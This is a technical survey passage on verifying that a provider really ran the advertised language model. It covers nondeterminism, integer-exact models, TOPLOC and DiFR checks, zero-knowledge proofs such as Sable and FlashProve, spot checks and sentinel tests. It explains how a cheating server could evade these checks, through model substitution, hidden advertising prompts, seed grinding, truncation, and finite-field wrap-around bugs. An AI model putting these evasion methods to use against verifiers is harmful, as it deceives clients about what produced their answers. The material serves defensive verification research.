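Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 is rounded from 1,234 to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if we add the two 4s first, we get 8, and 1,230 + 8 is rounded from 1,238 to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports 102 different results from adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, although their exact sum is zero.

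The lab found that results vary because the batch size changes, which is the number of requests that the server processes together. In a large batch, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end. The order of the additions, and so the result, depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. People often blame the unpredictable order in which the cores finish their work, but a GPU that repeats the same matrix product on the same data returns the same bits every time.

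These tiny differences can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores scores higher, and every later token then continues a different text. The lab asked the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", always taking the token with the highest score, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are true.

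When the lab rewrote the GPU routines so that the batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for serving language models. Results can still differ if the GPU or software version changes, if the model is split across more GPUs, or if a finished text is read in one pass instead of generated token by token. This last difference complicates checking, because reading a reply in one pass is much faster than generating it again.

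Random sampling is easier to control. In the common Gumbel-max method, the server multiplies random noise for each token by a setting called the temperature, adds the result to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. A seed determines all the noise. If the client and server use the same seed, their choices can differ only when rounding changes the order of two nearly equal totals.

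### Replacing the model with an exact function

*Sable* avoids floating-point rounding by replacing the model with a function on integers, which the server must run for its customers. Integer addition is exact, so the order of the additions does not affect the result. The weights and the inputs to most matrix products are integers from −127 to 127. Wherever the function rounds a number or takes an exponential, a published rule or table determines the result. If two tokens tie for the highest score, the function selects the one that comes first in the vocabulary. Sampling also uses integers, so tokens less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the most likely token can never appear.

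A published program converts an ordinary 16-bit model into this form. The conversion makes the model slightly worse:

| | Increase in perplexity | Same top token as 16-bit model | MMLU, 16-bit → integer | GSM8K, 16-bit → integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% | 86.3% | 83.2% → 81.8% | 88.6% → 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 82.4% | 81.8% → 80.4% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.9% | 88.7% | 79.6% → 78.0% | 92.7% → 91.4% |

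The first two columns are results on Wikipedia text. MMLU is made up of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K of school-level math problems. For comparison, an ordinary 8-bit floating-point version of Qwen2.5-32B had 0.7% higher perplexity than the 16-bit model and the same top token at 95.5% of positions.

An agreement of 86.3% means that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B rank different tokens first at about one position in seven, even when given the same preceding text. If each version generated a reply on its own, the replies would soon differ. The small losses on MMLU and GSM8K suggest that most of these replies are about equally good, but behavior can change without much effect on scores. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a rambling step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the 16-bit version.

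About a third of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B comes from storing queries and keys, the numbers that attention compares, in 8 bits. Using 12 bits would remove that part of the gap, but *Sable* estimates that proofs would take 30% longer for 4,096 tokens and 68% longer for 16,384. *Maverick*, which uses whole numbers only for the matrix products, hardly changes perplexity.

Song objects that the integer model isn't what providers run today. A provider that kept its floating-point engine and tried to prove the replies with the integer function would fail on almost every long reply, because the two would disagree somewhere. The provider therefore has to serve the integer function. This is feasible, since *Sable*'s engine generated 429 tokens per second for 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 542 for an ordinary 8-bit server. But the proof doesn't show what the 16-bit model would have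 replied, so a client that chose the model for its benchmark scores needs the scores of the integer version.

### Re-running the model and comparing

The alternative is to keep floating point and accept any result close enough to a reference. The methods in this section compute the reference by running the model again, so whoever checks the reply must have the weights. The checker saves some work by reading the prompt and reply in one pass.

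*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares values from the model's last layer. Once every 32 tokens, the server takes the 128 largest values, which rounding affects least, and encodes them in 258 bytes as the coefficients of a polynomial. The checker recomputes the values and compares their exponents, which give each number's rough size, and their mantissas, which hold the remaining digits. For 16-bit models, it rejects the reply if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects the reply if, among values whose exponents match, the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 steps or a median of more than 8.

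Honest runs stayed well inside these limits. Across different GPUs and attention routines, at most 28 exponents differed, and the mean and median mantissa differences never exceeded 6.3 and 4, respectively. Ong and colleagues found no false alarms. Their check detected every substitution they tried among four models, 16-bit runs presented as 32-bit ones, and three hidden prompts, including one telling the model to advertise a vitamin supplement. The largest tests used 2,000 prompts per model. With no false alarms in 2,000 independent trials, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.15%.

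*TOPLOC* does not reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit models, because their values differ by about as much as those from different honest machines. It also doesn't check how the server chose the tokens, so a server can generate the reply with a small model, run the advertised model over the finished text once, and submit the genuine values from that run.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks the server's choice of tokens. The client and server share a seed, so the checker can add the same noise to the model's token scores and see which token it would have picked. It then measures how far the server's token falls below that one in the noisy scores, a gap of zero if the two match. More than 98% of tokens typically match, even between different honest machines, so a single token reveals little and the checker averages the gap over many tokens.

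For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the table shows how often a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a faulty server scored worse than one from an honest server. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Deviation | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit storage of earlier tokens' keys and values | 0.9218 | 0.9976 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5561 | 0.7016 | 0.7688 |

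If at most 1% of honest batches may fail, the check detects the temperature change no better than guessing, even with 10,000 tokens. A few thousand tokens are enough when the checker uses the same hardware and software as the server. Karvonen and colleagues also describe a version that compares compressed internal values. It needs only two to four tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but like *TOPLOC*, it doesn't check how the server chose the tokens.

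Sharing the seed makes cheating harder. A checker without the seed can measure how surprising the tokens are on average, but a server running a quantized model can adjust its temperature until that average looks right. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, this adjustment made such a checker little better than guessing, while the check that used the seed still worked.

These detection rates apply only to the deviations that the researchers tried, so they are not soundness errors. A server that knows the threshold could try to stay just below it.

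### What a wider tolerance lets through

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. In the checker's own run, the candidate next tokens "safe", "fine" and "unsafe" score 7.30, 7.27 and 7.10. The check accepts any token whose score is within a set tolerance of the highest. With a tolerance of 0.01, it accepts only "safe", so it rejects an honest server whose rounding errors put "fine" slightly ahead. A tolerance of 0.05 prevents this false alarm but lets any server choose between "safe" and "fine". With a tolerance of 0.25, a server can also answer "unsafe" and pass the check.

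The number of acceptable replies grows quickly with length. If one token in 50 has a single acceptable alternative, a 1,000-token reply contains about 20 two-way choices, so a malicious server can pick any of roughly a million acceptable replies.

A tolerance thus replaces the single correct output f(x) with a set of acceptable outputs A(x), and soundness becomes

Pr[client outputs a y with y ≠ ⊥ and y not in A(x)] ≤ s.

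Widening the tolerance enlarges A(x), the set of outputs that count as correct, which lowers the honest failure rate c. It also weakens the guarantee, even if the bound s stays the same, because some outputs that used to be wrong now count as correct.

The *DiFR* measurements show this trade-off on real hardware. The next table shows how many single tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B score above two possible thresholds when the checker uses an H200, a newer GPU than the A100.

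| Threshold | Honest server, H200 | Honest server, A100 | 4-bit model, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 1 in 10,000 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | more than 1 in 100 |
| 6.53 | fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

A threshold of 0.91 works well if every honest server uses an H200. To give honest A100 servers the same false alarm rate, the checker has to raise the threshold to 6.53, and then it flags the 4-bit model less often than the honest A100. These counts leave out tokens that the checker's sampling rule excludes, which made up about 0.1% of the A100's tokens and 1.1% of the 4-bit model's. The checker can still tell the two apart from those tokens and from averages over many scores.

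The checker also has to decide which servers count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues ran the unmodified model with another common program, from Hugging Face, and its average score was 0.06, worse than the 4-bit model's 0.05. They left this setup out of their main honest group for the model and let users decide whether such differences are acceptable.

Some shortcuts cause errors no larger than an honest server's rounding errors. Song's own proposal keeps floating point and allows each sampled step a margin for rounding. Song estimates that a server running Qwen3-4B could ignore the earlier tokens that matter least and still stay within that margin. If the server knew in advance which tokens those were, it could skip 12–15% of the computation for a text of about 4,000 tokens, and 34–55% for 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

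### What the statement must name

The server can cheat even with an exact function if the statement omits part of what determines the reply. *Sable*'s statement contains a commitment to the weights, the sampling and length settings, the prompt, the reply, and a random number from the client.

The weight commitment must come from a source other than the server. Otherwise, the server can commit to a model that takes less compute, run it correctly and supply a valid proof. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that the two sides of any verifiable computation must agree on what function the server is computing. Constants outside the weights must also come from another source, since a server that supplied its own table of exponentials could change the model's behavior without changing the weights. Anyone can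 check an open model's commitments by recomputing them. If the weights are secret, a commitment published in advance can only stop the provider from giving some customers a different model.

The statement must also cover every token the model read. Otherwise, a server could add a hidden system prompt that makes the right model advertise vitamin supplements, or save money by dropping the start of a long conversation. *Sable*'s client converts its text to tokens itself and requires the full sequence, including any system prompt. This doesn't suit a provider that keeps its prompt secret. Song's design has such a provider commit to the prompt in advance, so it can't change the prompt unnoticed, but the client still doesn't know what the prompt contains.

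A provider can also use a different prompt without intending to deceive the client. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Three differed noticeably from the 16-bit reference, and their advertised settings did not obviously explain why. Two of these, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

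If the server chooses the sampling seed, it can try many seeds and select which reply to return. Suppose the model recommends a certain brand in 1% of its replies. A server that tries 300 seeds has a 95% chance of finding such a reply, and that reply is a genuine output of the right model. In *Sable*, the client sends a random 256-bit number, and the seed is a hash of this number, the weight commitment, the prompt and the settings. The settings include the temperature, because a server that could change it could make the replies more or less varied. At temperature zero, the seed has no effect.

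Finally, the statement needs a stopping rule. Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so cutting a correct reply short at any point also leaves a correct run of the model. A server could cut "You can take both, unless you have kidney disease" after the word "both" and prove that the model wrote those words. *Sable* notes that FlashProve, a proof system from Anthropic, accepts replies cut short in this way. *Sable* requires the reply to end with a special stop token or reach a maximum length, with no earlier stop token. The client must also know the maximum length, or the server could set it to 20 tokens and pass off a reply cut there as complete.

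## Complete proofs of language-model inference: guarantees, cost and programming errors

Once the client and server agree on an exact function and a complete statement, the server can prove a whole reply with the tools from the earlier sections. The main systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. The provider commits to the weights, once per model.
2. The server runs the model and sends the reply.
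3. The server runs the model again over the prompt and the finished reply. It commits to the trace, which consists of the intermediate values that the proof needs, such as rounded results, exponentials and remainders.
4. The server proves each step of the computation, working back from the reply to the prompt. It uses sum-check for the matrix products and lookup tables for most other operations, and computes the challenges by hashing.
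5. The client compares the weight commitment with the published one, recomputes the challenges and checks the server's messages.

Because the reply already exists in step 3, the server can process all its tokens together instead of one at a time. The trace can still be too large for both the GPU's memory and the computer's main memory. In *Sable*, which Tomer Solberg developed at MoonMath.ai, running Qwen2.5-32B on a text of 16,384 tokens produces a trace of about 600 billion numbers. The server therefore goes through the model twice, one layer at a time. It commits to each layer's values in the first pass and recomputes what it needs for the proof in the second.

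### Proving one value of a committed list

At the end of a sum-check on a matrix product, the client needs the value of the weights' multilinear extension at a random point. A Merkle tree lets the server show individual blocks of the list of weights, but this value depends on every entry. *Sable* uses BaseFold, which repeatedly folds the list in half until one number remains.

The server folds a list with a number r by replacing each neighboring pair (a, b) with (1 − r)a + rb. Folding the list (5, 5, 7, 10) from the sum-check example with 3 gives (5, 16), and folding that with 5 gives 60, which is the value of the original list's extension at the point (5, 3).

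A cheating server could alter a single pair, and the client can't check every pair. The server therefore works with Reed–Solomon encodings of the lists and commits to them as it goes. Two symbols of an encoded list determine one symbol of the encoding of the folded list, so the client can check the folding at random places. Encodings of different lists differ in at least half their places, so a false result is unlikely to pass many such checks. *Sable*'s client makes 153. In the full protocol, the server folds with fresh random challenges, and a further sum-check connects the result to the point the client asked about.

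### From zkLLM to whole replies

zkLLM, published in 2024, combined sum-check for matrix products with a lookup argument for nonlinear steps and a special protocol for attention. According to *Sable*, it proved models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes per inference. The following year, Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, presented a system that could prove a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

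In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that neither zkLLM nor zkGPT proved a full reply. They describe zkLLM as covering particular components, such as softmax, and zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. They present their own system as the first to prove every generated token efficiently. Two more systems, FlashProve and *Sable*, followed in November 2026. Researchers at Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, among others, developed FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

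| | DeepProve | FlashProve | *Sable* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2, Gemma 3 | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters), up to 1,024 tokens | Qwen2.5-32B and two Qwen3 models, up to 16,384 tokens |
| What one proof covers | all generated tokens | by default, one token | the whole reply, with its sampling and stopping rule |
| Proving speed | 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, 86 for Gemma 3 | about 110 tokens per second | 34–48 tokens per second for 4,096-token texts |
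| Proving time compared with plain inference | not comparable | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Checking a proof | 1–3.7 seconds | 17–21 seconds, for 18.8 MB | 19–56 seconds, for 111–500 MB |
| Hides the weights | yes | yes | no |

FlashProve and *Sable* each used one GPU. Gailly and colleagues raised DeepProve's speed to 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the work over several machines.

The ratios to plain inference have different baselines. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a common program for serving models, running an 8-bit version of the model on eight GPUs. *Sable*'s baseline is its own engine for the integer function. A fairer comparison divides the proving time per token by the number of parameters the model uses for that token. By this measure, FlashProve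 is about as fast as *Sable* is on models that use all their parameters for every token, and 6 to 11 times faster than *Sable* is on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

FlashProve's speed also depends on proving many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 requests and 17 for a single request. The batch takes almost four minutes, while a single request of 1,024 tokens takes about one. Both are much faster than the only earlier proof for this model, which took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

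At public GPU prices, a *Sable* proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. This may be acceptable for a medical or legal question, or for an auditor who checks a few requests a day, but it would be a heavy surcharge on every message in a chat. The proof for Qwen2.5-32B at this length is 141 MB, or about 35 kB per token. *Maverick*'s server sends 400 times as much data per token for a model of the same size, but it doesn't have to compute a proof.

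### What each proof covers

According to *Sable*'s comparison of the two systems, a proof under FlashProve's default policy takes a window of up to 1,024 tokens and checks only the next token, which must have the highest score. This is narrower than Constantin's description, in which each reply comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it. To check a 500-token reply under the default policy, a client would need 500 proofs, or more than 9 GB of data. The speed of 110 tokens per second counts the tokens in the window, so the server proves one new token about every nine seconds.

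FlashProve also has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than requiring each token to have the highest score. As with the tolerances in the previous section, a looser standard gives a cheating server more replies to choose from. Neither policy checks random sampling, which most chat services use.

A *Sable* proof covers every token of the reply. At temperature zero, the server must show that no other token had a higher score. For each position in the reply, it compares the chosen token's score with the scores of all other tokens in the vocabulary (152,064 tokens in total for Qwen2.5-32B) and uses a lookup to prove that each difference is in the allowed range. At higher temperatures, each token gets a segment of a line, with a length proportional to its probability. The seed determines a point on the line, and the server proves that the point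 falls in the segment of the token it returned.

The weakness of *Sable* is its lack of secrecy. About 19,000 proofs reveal all the weights, so it suits only open models. *Sable* can prove four texts of 4,096 tokens together in 253 seconds instead of 370, but whoever checks that proof needs all four prompts, so a provider can't combine requests from different customers.

FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, but each commitment to the weights covers at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests in batches of 24. One GPU would take almost five years to use up a commitment, and a thousand GPUs would take less than two days. The provider then has to publish a new commitment, which takes 39 minutes to prepare, and customers can't tell from the two hiding commitments alone whether they contain the same weights.

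### Where an error of 2^-103 comes from

The round-by-round soundness error of *Sable*, about 2^-103, is the largest error of any single step. The steps differ a great deal:

- In an ordinary sum-check round, the polynomials have a degree of only a few, and the challenges come from a field with about 2^124 elements. The error is around 2^-121.
- A group of lookups can contain 2^30 entries. By the bound from the section on interactive proofs, a false entry passes with probability about 2^-94, which is larger than the stated total. *Sable* has a small proof of work worth 11 bits, which presumably belongs to this step and would reduce its error to about 2^-105.
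- The 153 random checks of the commitment are the weakest step. The proven bounds for this code allow a false list to pass each check with probability slightly above 0.71, the square root of one half. It passes all of them with probability around 2^-73. A proof of work worth 30 bits brings the error down to 2^-103.

Almost a third of the 103 bits come from the 30-bit hash search that each attempt requires. A machine that computes ten billion hashes a second finishes this search in about a tenth of a second, but it would still need around 30 trillion years to forge a proof, because each attempt succeeds with probability 2^-73. Faster hashing hardware would reduce the protection from the 30 bits, but it wouldn't change each attempt's probability of success.

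A smaller stated error doesn't necessarily mean a more useful system. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes. For 32 layers, the stated error is 3 × 10^-37, or about 2^-121. This is the sum of the errors of the layer proofs and hashes, each assumed to be at most 2^-128. But Wang measured proofs of a complete layer only for models that use up to 128 numbers per token, and proving a layer of that size took 94 seconds on a processor. GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token and Qwen2.5-32B uses 5,120.

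### Equations that hold only modulo a prime

A soundness bound applies to the equations that the client checks. If those equations allow a wrong computation, the server can prove it without relying on chance. Programmers can easily write such equations by mistake in a finite field, where an equation can hold modulo the prime but be false for whole numbers (wrap-around).

Suppose a model must divide 47 by 10 and drop the remainder. The server supplies a quotient c and a remainder r, and the client checks that 47 = 10c + r and that r is between 0 and 9. For whole numbers, the only solution is c = 4 and r = 7. But if the equation is checked modulo 101, c = 35 and r = 0 also pass, because 350 = 47 + 3·101. Every remainder from 0 to 9 has some quotient that passes. The client can rule out the wrong quotients by also checking that c is between 0 and 9. Then 10c + r is at most 99, so it can't wrap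 around, and only the correct quotient passes.

zkLLM and zkGPT use primes so large that any intermediate value fits easily. For speed, *Sable* uses the prime 2,130,706,433, while sums inside the model can reach about half that size. Every operation therefore needs its own bounds, and leaving one out can be enough to break the proof.

Before most matrix products, for example, the model normalizes a list of numbers by dividing each one by a value based on the square root of the sum of their squares. *Sable* looks up the square root in a table that covers numbers between 2^14 and 2^16, so the server first scales the sum into this range by a power of four. The server should divide a sum of 130,050 by 4 and round down to 32,512.

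A cheating server could claim that it multiplied by 2^14 instead. The true product is 2,130,739,200, far outside the table, but modulo the prime it becomes 32,767, which is in the table. The rest of the proof would then treat the sum of squares as about 2 instead of 130,050, and the normalized numbers would be about 255 times too large.

*Sable* prevents this with one more lookup, which requires the sum to be below 2^16 whenever the server multiplies it. Without this bound, as Solberg points out, the false scaling of 130,050 would pass. An honest server multiplies only sums below 2^16, so its proofs pass with or without the bound, and tests that use only honest proofs can't detect a missing bound.

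Besides wrap-around, the client has to guard against invalid positions in list lookups. When the server has to point to an entry in a list, it supplies the entry's position in binary, and the client uses the list's multilinear extension to look it up. For the list (16, 100), the extension is 16 + 84b, which gives 16 for b = 0 and 100 for b = 1. Without a check that b is 0 or 1, the server could choose b = −2. Modulo 101, the formula then gives 50, which isn't in the list. By choosing other values of b, the server could make the "entry" any number modulo 101.

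### Proofs about the proof system

Reviewers can miss a bound just as programmers can, so some developers have a computer check the security argument. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's team proved its protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. The team also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

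The Lean verifier is slow, so most clients would use a faster one in C++. The team tested the C++ verifier but did not prove it sound. It agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, which is good evidence against common mistakes. But the tests would reveal a missing bound only if one of them exploited it. A client with a lot at stake can run the Lean verifier as well.

The program that produces FlashProve's proofs has not been formally verified either. This matters less for soundness, because the client checks the proofs. A bug is more likely to make honest proofs fail. It could also expose the weights, because the client's checks can't detect whether the program used proper random numbers to hide them.

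FlashProve's developers don't promise that their paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code describe the same system. Someone has to compare the three by hand, and the team provides an interactive viewer to help. Constantin says that Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system, and that the team turned to Lean partly because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

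Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't check whether the developers stated the theorem they meant to prove. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* estimates that checking the statements for a full cryptographic protocol can require reading a thousand lines of Lean. The company, which makes proof systems, still found this significantly easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

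It also matters which parts of a system a formal proof covers. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the formal verification of SP1, Succinct's system for proving that an ordinary program ran correctly. The Foundation found that the work established soundness, and only for certain processor instructions, although the announcement had used the word "correctness". The proofs also assumed that SP1's "bus infrastructure" was correct.

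A sound proof system is little help if the program it runs has bugs. In 2026, Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had a quantum circuit efficient enough to break certain encryption keys in as little as nine minutes. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited memory and logic errors in Google's code to produce a proof of an even better result, without any advance in quantum computing. Google fixed the errors, which did not affect its scientific claims.

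Other researchers have begun to extend formal proofs to the code that people run. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translate cryptographic programs from Rust into Lean and use AI systems to help prove them correct. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, worked on the machine code of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs, which a computer can check. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves, and a mistake in those lines could make a proof meaningless without Lean reporting an error.

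## Spot checks that catch a cheating server only some of the time

A complete proof takes far longer than running the model, because the server has to prove every step. A spot check covers only a few steps. The server first commits to the whole trace. The client then picks random steps, and the server opens them for the client to recompute.

### How many samples are enough

If a fraction σ of the steps is wrong and the client checks k steps chosen independently, all k checks miss the errors with probability (1 − σ)^k.

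If half the steps are wrong, 20 samples miss them all about once in a million times, and 40 samples miss them all with probability 2^-40. If 1% of the steps are wrong, 20 samples miss them all 82% of the time and 40 samples 67% of the time. Reaching 2^-40 then takes 2,759 samples.

A server that swaps in a smaller model gets nearly every step wrong, so checking a few steps is enough to catch it. But a server can change the meaning of an answer with a single wrong step. It can run the advertised model until the reply reaches "Taking both medicines is", replace the model's next token, "unsafe", with "safe", and run the model correctly on the altered text from then on. If the reply has 1,000 tokens, a client that checks 40 token choices at random misses the wrong one 96% of the time. The server could also change one number inside one layer and compute everything after it correctly, which leaves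 one false equation in a trace of millions or billions of numbers.

According to Song, the system in *Seal, Then Sample* proved five of the 163 blocks of Llama 2 70B, including two that are always checked and three chosen at random. If a server cheats in a block that isn't always checked, the client catches it about 2% of the time. Song says that if the server computed the random choice itself by hashing, it could take just 12.5 milliseconds to find a sample that misses its error, so the system needs an outside source of randomness.

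### One answer or a long run of answers

With a soundness error of 2^-40, a client can rely on the check for each request separately. Many spot checks offer only a weaker guarantee, that a server which keeps cheating will probably get caught eventually.

Suppose an auditor picks 1% of requests at random and checks those perfectly, while the server cheats on every request. Each wrong answer goes unchecked with probability 99%, so the soundness error for a single request is 0.99. On average, the client accepts 99 wrong answers before the auditor catches one. The probability of catching the server at least once reaches 99% after 459 requests.

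Cheating less often doesn't change the average number of wrong answers a client accepts before it catches the server. If the server cheats on one request in ten, the client first catches it after about 1,000 requests instead of 100, but has still accepted about 99 wrong answers by then. If clients don't tell each other about the cheating they find, the server can repeat this with each of them. The catch also comes too late for a client that has already acted on a wrong answer.

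The server must not know which requests the auditor will pick. In one version of Song's design, the server sends a hash as soon as the reply ends, which fixes its record of the run. The client or auditor stores this hash before revealing the random seed for the check. Because the audit covers ordinary requests, a server can't pass it by recognizing test questions.

### Covert security and penalties

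Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell formalized this weaker promise in 2007 as covert security. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but would rather not get caught. A protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if the honest side detects cheating with probability at least ε, so the 1% audit has a deterrence factor of 0.01.

Whether this keeps a server honest depends on what it can gain and lose. Suppose a wrong answer earns the server an extra G if nobody notices, and costs it a penalty L if somebody does. A server that cares only about its average profit will stay honest if

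(1 − ε)·G < ε·L, or equivalently L > G·(1 − ε)/ε.

For ε = 0.01, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain. If a cheaper model saves the server a tenth of a cent per answer, a penalty of 10 cents is enough.

Anchuri and colleagues suggest that users could pay only for answers that pass the check. If the server charges one cent per answer, it loses at most that cent when an answer fails. If cheating saves the same tenth of a cent, withholding payment deters the server only if the check catches more than 9% of wrong answers. A 1% audit would also need a fine, or customers who leave when they hear of the cheating.

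Penalties work poorly when a single wrong answer is very valuable. If a false answer gets a fraudulent $1 million payment approved, the penalty would have to exceed $99 million, and the server's owner may not have that much to lose. An intruder who has taken over the server doesn't pay the penalty, and a faulty chip doesn't respond to incentives. A penalty also makes false alarms more serious, because the owner of an honest server would have to pay for them.

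### Random paths through a network

Anchuri and colleagues designed a spot check in which the client has a commitment to the model's weights and the server commits to the activations, the values of all the neurons during the run. The client picks a random output neuron. The server opens that neuron's value, the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights on those connections, and the client recomputes the neuron's value. The client then picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, working backward until it reaches the input.

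Checking paths replaced the first idea, which was to check isolated neurons. The traces of two different models often differ noticeably only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass even if the server had run the wrong model. A path always includes the later layers, and it ends at the input, which the server can't change.

In the small network from the section on interactive proofs, the correct output was (16, 100). If a server claims (16, 81), the client catches it only when the path starts at the second output, which happens half the time. In general, the server can confine its error to one neuron in a layer of N, and a random path passes through that neuron with probability 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the client would need to check about 2,800 random paths to have a 50% chance of catching the error.

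The formal guarantee is therefore limited to what Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness. It covers a server that runs a different model with substantially different output and commits to that model's actual trace. Full soundness, which would cover any output and any forged trace, remains an open problem for language models.

Anchuri and colleagues also tested some forged traces. In one attack on Llama-2-7B, they used gradient descent, which normally trains a network's weights, to search for activations that would match the committed model. Over about 3.5 million random paths, the average difference from the correct activations never fell below 0.373. In another attack, they swapped the most and least likely tokens in the model's output and adjusted the activations to fit. The smallest difference in that attack was 0.031.

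These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem because they measure how far the forged trace is from the correct one, which the client doesn't have. The client can only check whether each opened value follows from the values before it. A server that alters one neuron and computes the rest correctly can produce a trace that differs from the correct one in every later layer but passes nearly all of the client's checks.

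The method's main advantage is speed. For Llama-2-7B, the server commits to the trace in 5.8 milliseconds, and the client checks a 3.4 MB proof in about 12 milliseconds. On the same computer, a complete proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. But the spot check reveals the opened weights and activations, so a provider that keeps its model secret couldn't use it in this form.

### Choosing which layers to check

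Some layers affect the output more than others, so a client with limited time might check those first. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) ranks layers by a statistic of their weight matrices that tends to indicate how strongly a layer influences the output. The server commits to its activations. The client then selects layers, recomputes k random entries in each, and checks that they match the committed values within a tolerance.

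Suppose the client selects a faulty layer with probability p, and a fraction ρ of that layer's entries is wrong. The client then accepts with probability at most

1 − p·(1 − (1 − ρ)^k),

apart from the negligible chance that the server breaks the commitment. For p = 0.25, ρ = 0.5 and k = 10, the bound is about 0.75. Checking more entries hardly lowers it, because three times out of four the client doesn't look at the faulty layer at all.

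A fixed ranking also tells the server where it can cheat safely. Baser and colleagues therefore let the client sometimes ignore the ranking and choose layers at random. They tested this against a server that knew the client's policy:

| Client's policy | Attacks that escaped | Attacks that escaped and changed the output |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top-ranked layers | 100% | 3.98% |
| Half the time top-ranked, half random | 35.12% | 5.38% |
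| Always random | 19.82% | 10.62% |

With the fixed ranking, every attack escaped detection because the server avoided the layers the client would check, but few of these attacks changed the output. A client that cares only about the output might prefer the fixed ranking, though it would never notice a server that saves money by cheating in the other layers.

In the main tests on LLaMA 2 13B, which included adding noise to the weights and tampering with prompts, the method detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for *TOPLOC*. When the server approximated parts of the model with 4-bit numbers, the rates were 90% and 62%. The extra work took the server about a tenth of a second after a ten-second run. At a 96% detection rate, the method would soon expose a server that used these attacks regularly, but it still missed about one attack in 25.

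### Tests that the server cannot recognize

Another approach is to hide a test inside a real request. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, do this for clients that already encrypt their prompts and have the server run the model on the encrypted data. The protocol has four steps:

1. The client inserts a few extra tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the prompt. Three are usually enough.
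2. It sets the model's attention so that the sentinels and the real prompt have no effect on each other, and encrypts everything.
3. The server runs the model and returns the encrypted token scores for every position.
4. The client decrypts them and compares the sentinels' scores with a table that a trusted party computed in advance.

The scores identify a model very precisely. Pal and colleagues added up the differences in all the scores for three sentinels. Honest runs on a GPU differed by at most 10.91, while 8-bit versions of the models differed from the originals by at least 3,499. Even one more training step changed the total by at least 471. Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold between 15 and 20.

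To process only the sentinels, the server must guess their positions. With three sentinels and a 100-token prompt, it would guess correctly about once in 177,000 tries. But if it skips one random token, it passes the check whenever that token isn't a sentinel, which is 97% of the time. If it skips half the tokens, it passes about one time in eight.

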